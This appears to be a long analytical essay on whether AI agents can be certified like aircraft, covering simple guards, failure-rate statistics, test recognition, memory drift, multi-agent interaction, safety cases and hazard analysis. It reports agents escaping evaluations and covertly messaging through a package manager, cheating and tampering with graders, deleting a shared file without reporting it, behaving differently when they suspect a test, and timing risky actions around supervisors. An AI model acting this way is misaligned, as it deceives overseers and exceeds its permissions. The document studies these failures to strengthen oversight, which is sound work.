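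### Whether the guard is enough

The University of York's white paper *AI Guardrails* (2024) examines whether the popular idea of guardrails for AI is too simple, and how safety engineering could help make such controls more specific. A Simplex guard is specific because it has a stated limit, a measurement and a backup action. If such a guard can keep an agent within its limits, a certifier might need to examine only the guard and not the model. This would be very useful in practice, because developers often replace their models and nobody can verify one completely. Work by Hobbs and colleagues gives the idea some support, since a Simplex guarantee still holds when the main controller changes. But they regard such a guard as an addition to some confidence in the main controller, not a substitute for it.

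*Containing AI Agents Is Not the Same as Controlling Them* (Verma, 2026) is more sceptical. Verma wrote it for the Institute for Security and Technology, an American non-profit, after agents broke out of evaluations and reached real systems last summer. Verma argues that the ability to detect loss of control has not kept pace with AI's capabilities, and that people can't contain or control what they can't see. The institute's *What We Knew Would Happen Is Happening* offers some support. In two exercises in 2025, participants worked through an imagined loss of control at an AI laboratory, and existing arrangements for monitoring and response lagged well behind the models' capabilities.

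Verma's claim is slightly too strong. A network that blocks every outside connection can contain an agent even if nobody recognises what the agent is trying to do. But the company can't confirm that the block has held unless it also watches for traffic on the other side. Most limits need more observation than that. The F-16's system can measure height and speed directly, but the server agent's guard relies on a list of approved settings, so it will miss any harm an approved setting can cause.

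The guard may also stop being simple. When Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, detected and contained an autonomous agent in its own infrastructure in July, it relied substantially on AI-based defences. That may have been the right choice, but a certifier could not verify those defences the way engineers verify a pull-up manoeuvre. Certifying only the guard therefore makes most sense for limits that a simple device can measure and enforce, such as the number of servers an agent may change or the addresses it may contact. If only another AI can judge whether a limit has been broken, the certifier would have to assess that AI too.

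## How many tests a verdict needs

Engineers have to rely on trials when they cannot verify a device the way they verified the F-16's pull-up manoeuvre. Trials can refute a claim of control much more easily than they can support one, because the claim covers every situation inside the operating envelope. The claim is false if the controllers fail to regain control in even one of those situations, and a thousand successful trials show only that failures are uncommon.

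In practice the claim usually allows a small failure rate. Suppose the server agent's company claims at most one uncontrolled fault a year, meaning a fault that neither the guard nor the staff contain. At 500 tasks a day, that is one in 182,500 tasks. If such a fault occurs within the first 1,000 trial tasks, the claim is hard to believe, because a deployment that met it would fail in only about one in 180 runs of that length. A first failure after 500,000 tasks would be consistent with the claim. The company also has to set the envelope before the trials begin, or it could explain away each failure by adding a condition that excludes it.

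### The rule of three

Suppose every task has the same chance p of ending in an uncontrolled fault. The chance that n tasks all go well is (1 − p)ⁿ. To find the highest p that n clean trials leave plausible at 95% confidence, set that chance to 5%, as in the test with 20 drivers:

(1 − p)ⁿ = 0.05

n × ln(1 − p) = ln 0.05 ≈ −3

For small p, ln(1 − p) is almost exactly −p, so

p ≈ 3/n

By the rule of three, the true failure rate could still be about 3% after 100 clean trials and about 0.3% after 1,000.

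| Most uncontrolled faults allowed | Clean tasks needed | Time at 500 tasks a day |
|---|---|---|
| One a month | About 46,000 | 3 months |
| One a year | About 550,000 | 3 years |
| One in ten years | About 5.5 million | 30 years |

The company could shorten this by running the agent in 100 isolated copies of its network, which would complete 550,000 tasks in 11 days. If the plan allows one failure, the target of one fault a year requires about 866,000 tasks instead. An agent also has to be much better than the target to have a good chance of passing. If its true rate were exactly one uncontrolled fault a year, it would complete 550,000 tasks without a failure only 5% of the time. If its true rate were one fault in ten years, it would pass 74% of the time.

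The trial tasks must be a fair sample of the real work. Half a million password resets would be poor evidence about upgrades. The trials must also be independent of one another, which is doubtful if agents can see each other's work. *Causal Evidence for the Emergence and Spread of Reward Hacking* (Vaid, 2026) describes experiments with over 20,000 agents that tested whether they would cheat, meaning pass an automatic check without doing the task properly. When the shared record of earlier submissions was empty, 33% of agents cheated in the first round, compared with 94% of agents that had seen a teammate's cheat accepted. In networks of 256 agents, those with a cheating neighbour cheated 44% of the time, and the others 2%. Clean trials of isolated copies are therefore weak evidence about copies that work together.

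### One failure in a billion hours

Three years of testing is a heavy demand, but aviation sets a target more than 100,000 times stricter. A critical system on an airliner should fail catastrophically less than once in a billion hours of operation. Littlewood and Strigini (1993), in *Validation of Ultra-High Dependability for Software-based Systems*, point out that this target is reasonable. Over 30 years, a fleet of 1,000 aircraft would still have about a 10% chance of at least one such failure, and each aircraft has many critical systems.

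In *The Infeasibility of Quantifying the Reliability of Life-Critical Real-Time Software*, the NASA researchers Butler and Finelli calculated how long testing a life-critical system would take. If the system has a one-in-a-billion chance of failing on a ten-hour flight, one copy would run for an average of 10 billion hours, or about 1.14 million years, before failing. Testing 10,000 copies at once would reduce the average wait for the first failure to 114 years, but such equipment is usually too expensive to test more than ten copies.

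Repairing the program after each failure and extrapolating the improvement does not help much. When Butler and Finelli did this with data from an experimental program, they estimated that programmers would have to remove 23 bugs to reach the target, and that finding the last one would take about 340,000 years. The easily triggered faults appear early, and those that remain are rarely triggered. In Littlewood and Strigini's figures from tests of a command and control system, the total testing time rose nearly twelvefold between the 40th and 130th failures, but the expected time to the next failure rose less than fourfold.

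Littlewood and Strigini also calculated what an observer should expect after a clean test. If the observer starts with no opinion about the failure rate, and the system has run for t₀ hours without failing, the chance that it will run for another t hours is

t₀ / (t₀ + t)

A system that has run without a fault therefore has an even chance of lasting as long again. An observer would need to have seen a billion clean hours to expect a billion more with even odds. The formula also makes the server agent's result less reassuring. After three clean years, the chance of another clean year is 3/4, so the company should still allow for a 25% chance of an uncontrolled fault in the next 12 months.

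Aviation avoids this problem by not applying the billion-hour figure to software faults. For hardware, engineers combine the known failure rates of parts. If two independent units each have a 1 in 100,000 chance of failing during a flight, the chance that both fail is 1 in 10 billion. For software, the industry's standard, DO-178C, sets requirements for how developers make the program. At its strictest level, they must trace every requirement to the code and to tests, and show that the tests exercise every decision in the program. The standard offers no guidance on predicting reliability from measurements of development. *Software Reliability and the Misuse of Statistics* quotes a passage stating that the available methods "did not provide results in which confidence can be placed".

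Littlewood and Strigini consider it unreasonable to exempt software from numerical risk targets when other sources of risk have them. They doubt that a good development method can substitute for such a target. If all n products of a method have succeeded, an observer with no prior opinion should give the next one a (n + 1)/(n + 2) probability of success. After five successes, that is 6/7, or about 86%, so an AI developer whose last five models behaved well has modest evidence that the sixth will too. The US National Academies also warn that an organisation with the best process can still produce seriously flawed software. Approval of flight software is evidence of careful work, but it doesn't mean anyone has measured a failure rate of one in a billion.

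### Evidence that shortens the test

A certifier does not always start with no opinion. In a simple version of Littlewood and Strigini's model, earlier evidence counts as b additional clean trials, and the bound becomes

p ≈ 3/(b + n)

Suppose a nearly identical deployment at another company has already completed 400,000 clean tasks. Counting them in full would leave about 150,000 still to run, while counting each as half a task would leave about 350,000. No accepted measure exists of how similar two pieces of software are, so the assessor has to judge how much to count them, and that judgement can easily decide the result. An assessor who wants to predict a million hours without failure after a test of only 1,000 hours must rely almost entirely on what they believed before the test.

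Bishop, Bloomfield and colleagues (2011), in *Toward a Formalism for Conservative Claims about the Dependability of Software-Based Systems*, expect expert judgement to remain important, because people can rarely be certain of a claim about reliability. A small doubt can outweigh a strong claim, however. Suppose an expert is 99% sure that the server agent's guard misses at most one fault in 100,000. In the remaining 1% of cases, for all the expert knows, it misses every fault. The chance that it misses the next one could then be as high as

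0.99 × 0.00001 + 0.01 × 1 ≈ 0.01

which is one in 100.

A simple guard that testers can examine separately saves far more. If the guard misses at most one serious mistake in 100, the agent can make 100 a year and the company will still have only about one uncontrolled fault. The tester then has two easier claims to check. To be 95% confident of both together, the tester can require 97.5% confidence in each:

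- the agent makes at most one serious mistake in 1,825 tasks, which takes about 6,700 clean tasks, or two weeks' work
- the guard misses at most one in 100, which takes 368 planted faults, all caught.

This replaces 550,000 tasks. An agent that made one serious mistake a month would get through its part about 64% of the time.

The saving depends on the planted faults resembling the agent's real mistakes. A guard that caught 368 wrong settings might miss every deleted backup. Littlewood and Strigini describe a similar problem with two programs that separate teams write for the same job. Some inputs are harder than others, so when one program fails on an input, the other is more likely to fail on it too. Likewise, a guard may overlook the same mistakes as its agent.

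*Littlewood and Rushby's Approach*, as engineers know it, deals with this by asking whether the simple program contains any relevant fault at all. The question has a definite answer before any task arrives, so it does not depend on how hard the task is. *Littlewood and Rushby’s Approach Through Specialist Architecture* notes that the resulting formula is "pure arithmetic":

chance that both fail ≤ chance that the complex system fails × chance that the simple one is imperfect

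If the agent makes one serious mistake a month and the company is 95% confident that the guard is perfect, the company should expect at most 12 × 0.05 = 0.6 uncontrolled faults a year. That average includes a 5% chance that the guard is flawed and may miss one mistake after another. "Perfect" must mean that the guard stops every serious mistake the agent can make, and a guard that relies on a list of approved settings does not.

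### Measured rates for AI agents

Published rates of misbehaviour by AI agents are far above one in 182,500, but they measure something different. In December the security company Gray Swan launched the *Frontier Hazard Tracker*, a public record of its tests. It includes a cheating rate for 20 models, the share of runs in which the agent cheated, averaged over 25 scenarios. OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra cheated in 0.8% of runs and Google's Gemini 4 Neon in 8.0%. The highest rate was 62.8%, for Google's Gemini 3.8 Flash (Faisal 2026, *OpenAI and Anthropic Agents Cheat Far Less Than Rivals*).

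Faisal defines cheating as tampering with the scoring program, reaching a goal in a way that defeats its purpose, or crossing a boundary. In one run, an agent that had to free up space in a shared store deleted a 9,100-megabyte file that another team was using, and finished without reporting it.

At a rate of 0.8%, the server agent would cheat on four tasks a day, but the tracker doesn't support that prediction. Its average weights 25 scenarios equally, while the company has its own mix of tasks, many of which may offer nothing to gain by cheating. Cheating is also different from loss of control. Staff may still be able to stop an agent that cheats and repair the damage, while an honest mistake can spread beyond recovery. The number of runs also matters. Faisal reports that Gray Swan repeated each variant of a scenario five times, which makes at least 125 runs per model. Even a model that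 never cheated in 125 independent runs could have a true cheating rate of 2.4%, and repeats of the same scenario are less informative than independent runs.

Changing the wording of the instructions can greatly change such a rate. In *Reward-Hacking is potentially ill-defined*, Hoang (2026) asked OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra to show its own ability at chess, and the model used a chess engine in all 20 games. Hoang then added a definition of "your own ability" that required the model to rely on its own reasoning, and it used the engine in none of five games. No engine use in five games is compatible with a true rate of up to 45%, but the contrast with 20 out of 20 is clear. A certifier therefore needs to see the instructions as well as the score.

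The result also depends on what the testers detect. The UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests models before release, used an AI monitor to find cheating in its evaluations and treats the figures as lower bounds. NIST, the American standards agency, similarly describes its figures as detections by its current tool. The rate of cheating also doesn't measure how serious the cheating is. The Decoder reports AISI's warning that the consequences could grow as models become more capable, even if they cheat no more often.

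Some findings are closer to loss of control than cheating is. Anthropic states that its Claude Mythos 5 model sometimes takes reckless or destructive actions to serve a user's goals, and that analysis of the model's internals indicates it is aware of crossing a line when it does. A certifier would still need to know how often this happens in the deploying company's kind of work, and whether its staff could stop it in time.

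*Your AIs don’t do what you want. This is really bad*, from Reward Hacking in the Wild, has collected 3,607 incidents from users' public posts, and its AI classifier rated 121 of them severe. The collection shows what kinds of failure to test for, but it doesn't give a failure rate, because nobody has verified the reports or knows how many tasks the agents completed without incident.

### When the agent recognises the test

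The rule of three bounds the failure rate under test conditions. The bound applies to real use only if the agent behaves the same way there. In 2015 Volkswagen admitted that its diesel cars contained software that detected emissions tests and cut pollution while they lasted. More such tests would only have produced more clean results. Volkswagen's engineers did this on purpose, but an AI model can learn to tell tests from real use without anybody intending it.

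Suppose the agent recognises a share s of the trials and behaves perfectly in those. In the others it fails at its true rate p, so the chance that a trial reveals a failure is only (1 − s)p. After n clean trials, the bound becomes

p ≈ 3/(n(1 − s))

If the agent recognises half the trials, the tester needs twice as many. If it recognises all of them, no number is enough.

AISI's *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (2 December 2026) reports that a pre-release version of Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5.2 considered in 96% of cases that it might be in an alignment evaluation, which tests whether a model does what its developers intend. With s = 0.96, the server agent would need 25 times as many clean trials. That is nearly 14 million, which would take 75 years at 500 tasks a day.

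That is a pessimistic reading, because a model that considers whether it is being tested may not be convinced that it is, and may behave no differently even if it is convinced. It may also have the same suspicion during ordinary work, in which case the tests are still representative. The bound fails only if the suspicion both differs between test and use and changes what the model does. The 96% figure doesn't establish either condition, but given that figure, the tester can't simply assume that the simple bound holds.

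Models' suspicion that they are being tested is also strongest in the scenarios where it most weakens the evidence. Anthropic found that an earlier model, Claude Mythos Preview, privately considered that it might be in a test in about 29% of transcripts from its main set of behavioural tests. The Institute for Security and Technology's *What Anthropic’s Mythos Preview Tells Us About AI Loss of Control Risk* reports that the share was highest in scenarios such as resistance to shutdown and highly autonomous work. Transformer's *Claude Mythos knows when it's breaking the rules* reports that similar suspicions in Claude Sonnet 4.5 made it hard to tell whether the model was well behaved or only performing for an evaluator. Anthropic's researchers concluded that this was not malicious, but evaluators still learn little about a model's usual behaviour if it behaves differently when it suspects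 a test.

Recognizing a test can also make an agent's measured failure rate too high, because an agent that believes nothing around it is real may do things it would avoid in actual use. That belief can be wrong, as in four incidents Anthropic examined. Testers had told Claude that it was in a simulation without internet access, but a configuration error had connected it to the real internet.

### What testers can do about it

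The most direct remedy is to make tests resemble real use and then check the resemblance. In *UK AISI Alignment Evaluation Case-Study*, Souly, Kirk and colleagues (2026) simulated a model's work as a research assistant inside an AI company. They also checked whether four models could tell transcripts of these tests from records of real use, and the models did little better than chance. For the server agent, a tester could build the trials from old requests, including their typing errors and missing details, then mix 100 trial transcripts with 100 real ones and ask the model to sort them. About 100 correct answers, which is about what guessing would give, would be reassuring, while 150 would mean that the trials need more work. Each new model needs its own check, since the four that Souly and colleagues tested are more than a year old.

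Realism can also be dangerous. AISI gave agents internet access in a cybersecurity test because a real attacker would have it, and in a small number of runs the agents took action against real people. AISI paused its highest-risk cyber tests and, according to its *Building a more secure environment for evaluating dangerous capabilities* (2026), resumed most of its testing in October, after tightening internet access and adding monitoring during tests. Testers therefore have to make the test environment convincing to the agent while keeping it isolated from people outside the test.

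Another remedy is to measure the suspicion and discount the trials it affects. Testers can read the model's written reasoning, but Anthropic says in its report on Mythos 5 that the model does not always put such awareness into words. Written reasoning may also become less useful. Taylor, Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues (2026), in *Evidence & Trends in AI Monitorability*, found that many of the properties that let people monitor AI systems are weakening, some faster than they expected.

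Researchers with access to a model's internal workings can measure its unspoken awareness of tests and suppress the internal activity that represents it, as Anthropic did for Mythos Preview. A tester can then run the same scenarios with and without the suppression. If the agent misbehaves more often with it, the original score was too favourable. If its behaviour doesn't change, the result is only mildly reassuring, because the suppression may have been incomplete. Suppression also alters the model, so these runs cannot simply count towards the 550,000. An outside certifier would need the developer's cooperation to do any of this.

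The company can also keep testing after release by mixing trial tasks at random into the agent's ordinary work. An agent that behaves well whenever it suspects a test then has a reason to behave well all the time, as long as it can't tell which tasks are real. The Institute for Security and Technology argues that control should no longer depend mainly on tests before release, and recommends staged deployment, live monitoring and repeated authorisation. Real tasks in a small first stage avoid the problem of an artificial test, and they count towards the total if they are typical of the later work. The company could use the server agent's first stage on 20 servers both to supply such tasks and to measure how fast faults spread.

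## Where AI agents differ from certified machines

A test result supports a verdict only if the system in use behaves like the one tested. For an aircraft or a valve, long experience justifies that assumption. Richard, Frase and colleagues (2026) ask whether it still holds for AI agents in *Testing and Evaluation of Agentic AI Systems In Military Command and Control*. The question is pressing for armed forces. In June the US Department of War announced a network of agents that will scan intelligence and offer commanders options, and promised "rigorous testing, operational evaluation and oversight".

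Richard and colleagues took 240 testing practices from 26 documents, mostly American, British and NATO ones, and identified eight assumptions the practices make about the system being tested. These assumptions, all of which hold less well for AI agents, fall into four groups: engineers can specify the system, it stays stable, its behavior can be understood from its parts, and a person can supervise it.

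An assurance case has a claim about a system, evidence for the claim, and an argument that connects the two. Richard and colleagues think AI agents mainly weaken the argument. A developer can run every required test and report the results honestly, yet those results may be poor evidence of how the agent will behave in use.

They reached this conclusion by comparing descriptions of methods with descriptions of agents, without running experiments. They accept that classified programmes may already have solved some of the problems. *Beyond Component Testing* (2026) gives a similar list of five mismatches, but it compares agents with a simplified form of classical testing, so the contrast with good engineering practice is probably smaller than either list suggests.

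### Specifying what the agent can do

Testers can't try every input, so they divide the inputs into classes that should produce the same kind of behaviour, try one from each class, and concentrate on inputs near the boundaries between classes. If a cash machine with a limit of £500 refuses a request for £510, it will also refuse one for £600.

An agent's actions are harder to group for testing than a certified machine's. Richard and colleagues imagine an agent that recommends how to reassign military units. One recommendation would move a maintenance unit between support areas. Another would move the unit that screens the main force, an hour before that force goes into action. A tester might put both in one class because they are reassignments, and try only the first. The danger comes from the combination and the timing, so a complete list of the units wouldn't help.

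The tester also has to decide whether the agent behaved correctly. *Towards Risk-free AI Agent Deployment* (2026) points out that there is often no single expected output, because the same request can produce several equally acceptable answers. An agent can also reach a good result in a dangerous way. The server agent, for example, might switch off the alarm program for two minutes and then complete an upgrade perfectly. Some testers therefore have another model judge the full record of what an agent did, but such judges are easy to mislead. Richard and colleagues cite an experiment in which changing an agent's written reasoning, but not its actions, raised a judge's false-positive rate by up to 90%.

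Engineers normally list a machine's inputs before they design its tests. An autopilot reads its height from a fixed set of instruments, whereas an agent chooses which files, websites and databases to read. This makes controlled experiments less reliable. Suppose a tester wants to know whether the server agent makes more mistakes on busy days, but the agent also reads fewer logs on those days. If mistakes increase, the tester can't tell whether the workload or the unread logs caused them. Checking the format of each input is often enough for a conventional controller, but it doesn't help much with an agent, because a correctly formatted web page can contain text that the agent treats as an instruction.

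Certified machines also have a fixed list of connections to other equipment, which integration tests cover. An agent may gain new tools after certification, or hand work to agents that didn't exist then. For the server agent, this mainly undermines the stop test. The assessor's 30-second measurement covered everything the agent could start on the day of the test, but a tool added a month later might start something the stop command doesn't reach.

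### Change after certification

The rule of three assumes that trials are independent draws from a process that doesn't change. *Certified Selective Automation of LLM Agent Evaluation* (2026), which studies how much agent evaluation people can safely leave to a model, found this assumption unreliable. Five attempts at the same booking task tend to succeed or fail together, because success depends mostly on how hard the task is.

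Suppose the server agent's 550,000 clean trials consisted of 110,000 tasks, each run five times. If all five attempts at a task always had the same result, the company would really have only 110,000 independent trials. The bound would then be

3/110,000 × 182,500 tasks a year ≈ 5 uncontrolled faults a year

instead of one. Statisticians have standard corrections for such clusters, but when the same paper applied them, they certified almost nothing at realistic numbers of tasks.

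Evidence about a machine normally remains valid until somebody declares a change, such as a new part or software version. Engineers then repeat the old tests (regression testing). An agent with a memory can change without anyone declaring it. In another example from Richard and colleagues, an agent tracks the ships around a naval task group. When one officer relieves another, the agent passes on its own inferences along with the observations, without marking which is which. Those inferences weren't in its memory during testing and affect what it does next, but no rule requires a new test because the software version hasn't changed.

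The server agent could change in the same way. In June it might save a note that a certain warning is always false, and in September it might ignore that warning when it is true. Even under Tuan and Sanyal's scheme, the agent's certificate would stay in force, because only its memory has changed.

The company could restore the agent's memory to its certified contents every night. The agent would then start each day as the testers examined it, but it would lose anything useful it had learned. This wouldn't work for the naval agent, whose job is to carry the picture from one watch to the next. Richard and colleagues suggest instead that the operator keep a frozen copy of the certified system, give it a sample of the live inputs, and compare its behaviour with that of the working agent. This would reveal changes in the agent, but the operator would still have to judge whether they were improvements.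 Nobody has established how much change should trigger a new test.

Machines also change, as gauges drift and metal fatigues, but engineers know which parts to inspect and can measure these changes against a reference. They have no such reference for checking a note in an agent's memory.

An acceptance test also needs a fixed objective. A thermostat set to 20 degrees passes if the room reaches 20 degrees. An agent divides its objective into smaller ones and reorders them as circumstances change, which is a large part of its usefulness. But a sensible change of priorities can look the same from outside as a misunderstanding. If the server agent postpones a security update to deal with a full disk, the log shows a postponed update in either case, so the tester can't tell whether to pass or fail it.

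### Groups of agents and their supervisors

Engineers test parts before they test the whole, because a part that works alone should work in much the same way once installed. Conventional parts connect according to a written specification, but AI agents often communicate in ordinary language, so their interaction depends on what one writes and how the other interprets it. Richard and colleagues describe three agents that separately plan supplies, strikes and reconnaissance for one operation. Each plan is sound on its own, but the three assume different positions and timetables. No test of a single agent could reveal this fault, because it exists only once somebody combines the plans.

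In another cited experiment, attackers tried to get unsafe output from two models. Each model alone complied less than 3% of the time, so adding the two rates would predict less than 6%. When the attackers used the models together, they succeeded 43% of the time. This result casts doubt on staged integration tests and on any calculation that derives a system's failure rate from those of its parts. Testing the whole group instead can produce results too noisy to interpret. For seven of ten recent designs for coordinating agents, the reported effect was smaller than the variation between repeated runs.

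The last assumption is that a person can supervise the system. A pilot who learns how an aircraft responds can rely on that knowledge for years, but a supervisor's understanding of an agent goes out of date as the agent changes, and so does the result of any planted-fault test. Approval records are a poor substitute because, as Richard and colleagues point out, approval rates rise both when an agent improves and when approving becomes a habit. Their review doesn't assess how to restore this assumption, because that would require experiments with people and a stable agent to compare them against.

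### Which differences matter for the verdict

There are no validated equations for how a large AI model behaves, so an assessor can't prove the model uncontrollable by a calculation like Stein's for the X-29. The assessor can still prove a deployment uncontrollable from facts about its surroundings, such as a leak that no command can undo or a fault that spreads faster than staff can repair it.

Changes in memory and self-chosen inputs can therefore make a verdict of "shown controllable within stated limits" out of date, but they don't affect a verdict of "shown uncontrollable" if its proof depends on the agent's surroundings.

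Unlike a certified machine, an agent may also model its controllers and act on what it expects them to do. A gust of wind does not respond to how tired the pilot is, but agents already form theories about the people and programs that check their work. *Agent-Boundary Uncertainty* (Autio, 2026) describes an incident in OpenAI's internal cybersecurity tests in which some agents found the published paper and code for the test and developed a mistaken theory of how the grader worked. Agents that recognize when they are being tested show the same ability.

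Such an agent could defeat a control without hostile intent. Suppose the server agent learns that staff question risky changes during the day but rarely at night, and starts scheduling them at night. The staff meet their deadline for about 64% of faults overall, but that average could combine a day shift that almost always meets it with a night shift that almost never does. If the faults moved to the night, the success rate would fall towards zero, even though the staff were no slower and the agent made no more mistakes.

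The strict definition of controllability still works when an agent can respond to its controls, because it covers every possible outcome, including the agent's least convenient response. The practical version, which sets an agreed limit on probability, is much more vulnerable because the probability now depends on how the agent responds. If an agent can time or conceal an action, a certifier should therefore use the response time of the slowest staff shift rather than the average. A limit that works at all hours, such as a blocked network connection, doesn't have this weakness.

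### Long's argument about the system boundary

Long (2026), in *Safety Cases Have an Agent Foundations Problem*, doubts that safety engineering can yet deal with advanced AI at all. Long is a doctoral student in the University of York's safety assurance community, so the criticism comes from inside the field. In the November post, Long argues that anyone who tries to apply the usual methods immediately runs into unsolved scientific problems in agent foundations, the theoretical study of what agents are and how they reason.

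Safety assurance begins with a system boundary. Designers put what they control inside it and treat everything else as the environment. Some risks they are responsible for go unmanaged if they draw it too tightly, and they have to answer for risks they can't influence if they draw it too widely. They then state the conditions in which the system will operate, usually considering only its intended use and not attacks on it.

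The incident Autio describes shows how hard it is to draw the boundary around an AI agent. OpenAI's models got around controls meant to isolate them from the internet. They used an internal package manager, a program that supplies software components, as a message board to share discoveries between runs that should have been independent. They eventually compromised parts of OpenAI's and Hugging Face's infrastructure. Autio asks whether the agent was the model's weights, one running copy, a copy with its memory and tools, or the whole group that communicated through the message board. Each answer would give the developer something different to fix, and a tester who examined one copy at a time would have missed the message board.

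Gorbachev argues in *Compound Agents Agenda* that researchers know far too little about what counts as the "self" of a current AI agent. The philosopher Christian List, interviewed by Franklin and Rachman (2026) in *Q&A*, discusses group agency, the idea that a firm or a state can be an agent in its own right. If that is correct, a group of AI copies might also be an agent.

The other steps are no easier. Stating the operating conditions has limited use if the agent can change them, for example by installing software or renting computers. Excluding attacks is reasonable when the attacker is an outsider, but it also excludes the case where the system itself works against its controls.

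Others share Long's pessimism. Westover (2026), in *Safety-case-based pacing is not the right way to pace right now*, writes that nobody currently knows, even in theory, how to make a compelling case that a model capable enough to be dangerous is safe. OpenAI's *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training*, published in September, calls such cases an aspiration and acknowledges how hard it is to make them as rigorous as those in aviation or nuclear power.

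### Certifying the surroundings instead

The best reply to Long is that a certifier may not need to explain the agent. *Clear, Compelling Arguments* (Feakins, Habli and Morgan, 2026) defines a safety case as a structured, defensible argument that a system is acceptably safe to deploy in a given context, and that argument can rest largely on the context. If a network really blocks every outside connection, the customers' data stays inside whether the agent is one copy or a thousand, and whether or not it is honest. The kind of specific guardrail the University of York has in mind works on the same principle. The certifier can draw the boundary around everything that can act through a known set of channels, without deciding where the agent's "self" ends.

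This works only if the certifier knows every channel, if some device can recognise a forbidden action on each one, and if the agent can't alter that device. These conditions become harder to meet as the server agent's permissions widen.

| The agent may | What the certifier needs to know |
|---|---|
| Read settings, with no outside connection | That the block works |
| Change approved settings on 20 servers, under a guard | That the guard works, and how fast faults spread |
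| Run its own scripts on all 200 servers | Whether a script could disable the guard or hide a change |
| Open outside connections | Whether the agent will send out customers' data |
| Write to staff and ask for new permissions | Whether the agent will mislead them |

In the first two rows, the certifier can treat the model as a black box. In the third, carefully separating the guard from the servers might still be enough. The last two rows require evidence about how the agent will behave. The OpenAI incident suggests that the list of channels is the weakest point, because a package manager, which is used to fetch software, doesn't look like a way for agents to communicate with each other.

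A more sophisticated guard could estimate whether each action would cause harm, but then the same problem arises in the guard. *A Safety Guarantee and Its Boundary* makes this objection to a guardrail proposed by the computer scientist Yoshua Bengio and colleagues. Their guarantee holds only if the guardrail's model of the world is adequate. According to this critique, nobody can ensure that without already having what the guarantee was supposed to provide. Bengio and colleagues state this condition openly and leave the question of how to meet it for future work.

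When an agent's surroundings are not enough to support the safety argument, the argument has to rest on the agent itself. *An alignment safety case sketch based on debate* (2025) describes what this would require for an agent trained through debate. The developer would have to show that the agent has become good at debating, that being good at debating implies being mostly honest, that the agent won't become significantly less honest in use, and that the deployment can tolerate some errors. The last of these claims is again about the surroundings. The sketch identifies open research problems that must be solved before a developer could show all this. It also relies on further training during deployment to keep the agent honest, so the model would keep changing after it was certified.

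Long's argument therefore doesn't rule out certifying the server agent with narrow permissions. It does apply to an agent that can run any code and negotiate with the staff, and companies will want to give that freedom to the highly capable systems Long is concerned with. Narrow permissions also become less reliable as agents become more capable, since a more capable agent may find more uses for each permission.

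### Pilots, drivers and companies

Engineers already certify systems that contain people, who learn and anticipate, so these abilities can't by themselves rule out certification. Pilots adapt so well that they can conceal the faults of a bad aircraft, as Cooper and Harper found. Drivers slow down for speed cameras, and companies prepare for inspections. AI agents act, observe the result and try again, but *Risks and Controls for Multi-Agent Systems* (2026) points out that self-driving cars and chess engines do this too. It says that agents built on language models differ in their general-purpose abilities, which are also very uneven compared with people's.

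Engineers have long experience of how drivers vary, so a test with 20 drivers gives some idea of how the next one will cope. Test results are harder to generalize for an AI agent, which may handle a difficult upgrade but fail at something any technician could do. Pilots also have a strong reason to fly safely because a crash could kill them, while an agent faces no such danger. And a thousand copies of one model might make the same mistake in the same minute, which is unlikely with a thousand pilots.

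In other ways an agent is easier to assess than a person, because a tester can copy it, return it to an earlier state, erase its memory and give it half a million tasks.

An agent that keeps its memory can change after certification, so it needs something closer to a pilot's licence than to an aircraft's design approval. An aviation authority approves an aircraft's design once and reviews later modifications. It licenses pilots separately, and airline pilots must regularly repeat their checks even if nobody has reported a change in them. Companies, the nearest existing thing to a group of agents, face recurring audits and rules that divide sensitive tasks between several people. Those rules are less effective when the tasks are divided between copies of the same model.

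### Which engineering criteria carry over

In the table, "usable now" means an assessor can apply the criterion to an agent with existing methods. "Narrow deployments only" means the criterion works only if the company restricts the agent's permissions, memory or range of tasks enough. "No known method" means there is no known way to apply the criterion to the agent or its model, even if it works well for conventional machines.

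| Criterion | Status | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| Reading permissions from the configuration | Usable now | A technician doesn't need to understand the model |
| Steering and observing the surroundings | Usable now | Server settings and copied data have describable states |
| Timed drills for stopping and restoring | Usable now | They must be repeated when the agent gains new tools |
| Regular tests of a simple guard | Usable now | The guard is an ordinary device |
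| Cooper and Harper's questions for supervisors | Usable now | They measure the strain on people |
| Sampling which outputs a user can obtain | Narrow deployments only | It needs short tasks and a reliable way to score them |
| Time budget for correction | Narrow deployments only | It needs a measurable rate of spread and harm that staff can repair |
| Planted-fault tests of supervisors | Narrow deployments only | The display must reveal the fault, and the agent must stay much the same |
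| Operating envelope with margins | Narrow deployments only | Somebody must be able to measure the harm |
| Simplex guard with a backup action | Narrow deployments only | A simple device must be able to recognise the limit |
| Failure rate from clean trials | Narrow deployments only | Trials must be independent and resemble real use |
| New tests after each declared change | Narrow deployments only | The company must freeze or reset the agent's memory |
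| Rank test or Bode's integral for the model | No known method | Nobody has validated equations for its behaviour |
| Predicting behaviour between tested points | No known method | Success at two similar tasks doesn't ensure success at a third |
| Predicting a group's behaviour from its members | No known method | The agents' messages arise only during use |
| Failure rate of an agent that anticipates its controllers | No known method | The rate depends on the controls themselves |
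| Proof of one failure in a billion hours | No known method | Testing would take too long even for ordinary software |

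## What a certifier could demand and how it would decide

Nobody yet certifies AI agents the way aviation authorities certify aircraft, but the criteria assessors can already apply are enough to draw up a file that a certifier could ask for.

| Item in the file | It fails if |
|---|---|
| Description of the deployment | The configuration contains a permission that the description leaves out |
| Hazard analysis | The developer has no limit or test for one of the hazards |
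| Supervision record | A safeguard depends on a condition that nobody has checked |
| Stop and restore drills | A process outlives the stop command, or the slowest shift misses the deadline |
| Planted faults | The guard or the staff miss more than the plan allows |
| Clean trials | Failures exceed the agreed number, or the agent can tell the trials from real work |
| Narrow claims about behaviour | The evidence is missing or has expired |
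| Access | The developer withholds something the certifier needs to check another item |

The hazard analysis comes early because it determines what the drills and trials have to cover.

### Hazard analysis with STPA

System-Theoretic Process Analysis (STPA), which the MIT engineer Nancy Leveson developed, is the method that Barrett and colleagues apply to AI. It has four steps:

1. The analyst lists the losses to prevent and the hazards, which are states of the system that can lead to those losses.
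2. The analyst draws the control structure, showing who controls what, by which actions and with what feedback.
3. For each control action, the analyst asks what happens if the controller fails to take it, takes it unnecessarily, takes it at the wrong time, or keeps it up for too long or too short a time.
4. The analyst works out why each unsafe action might occur.

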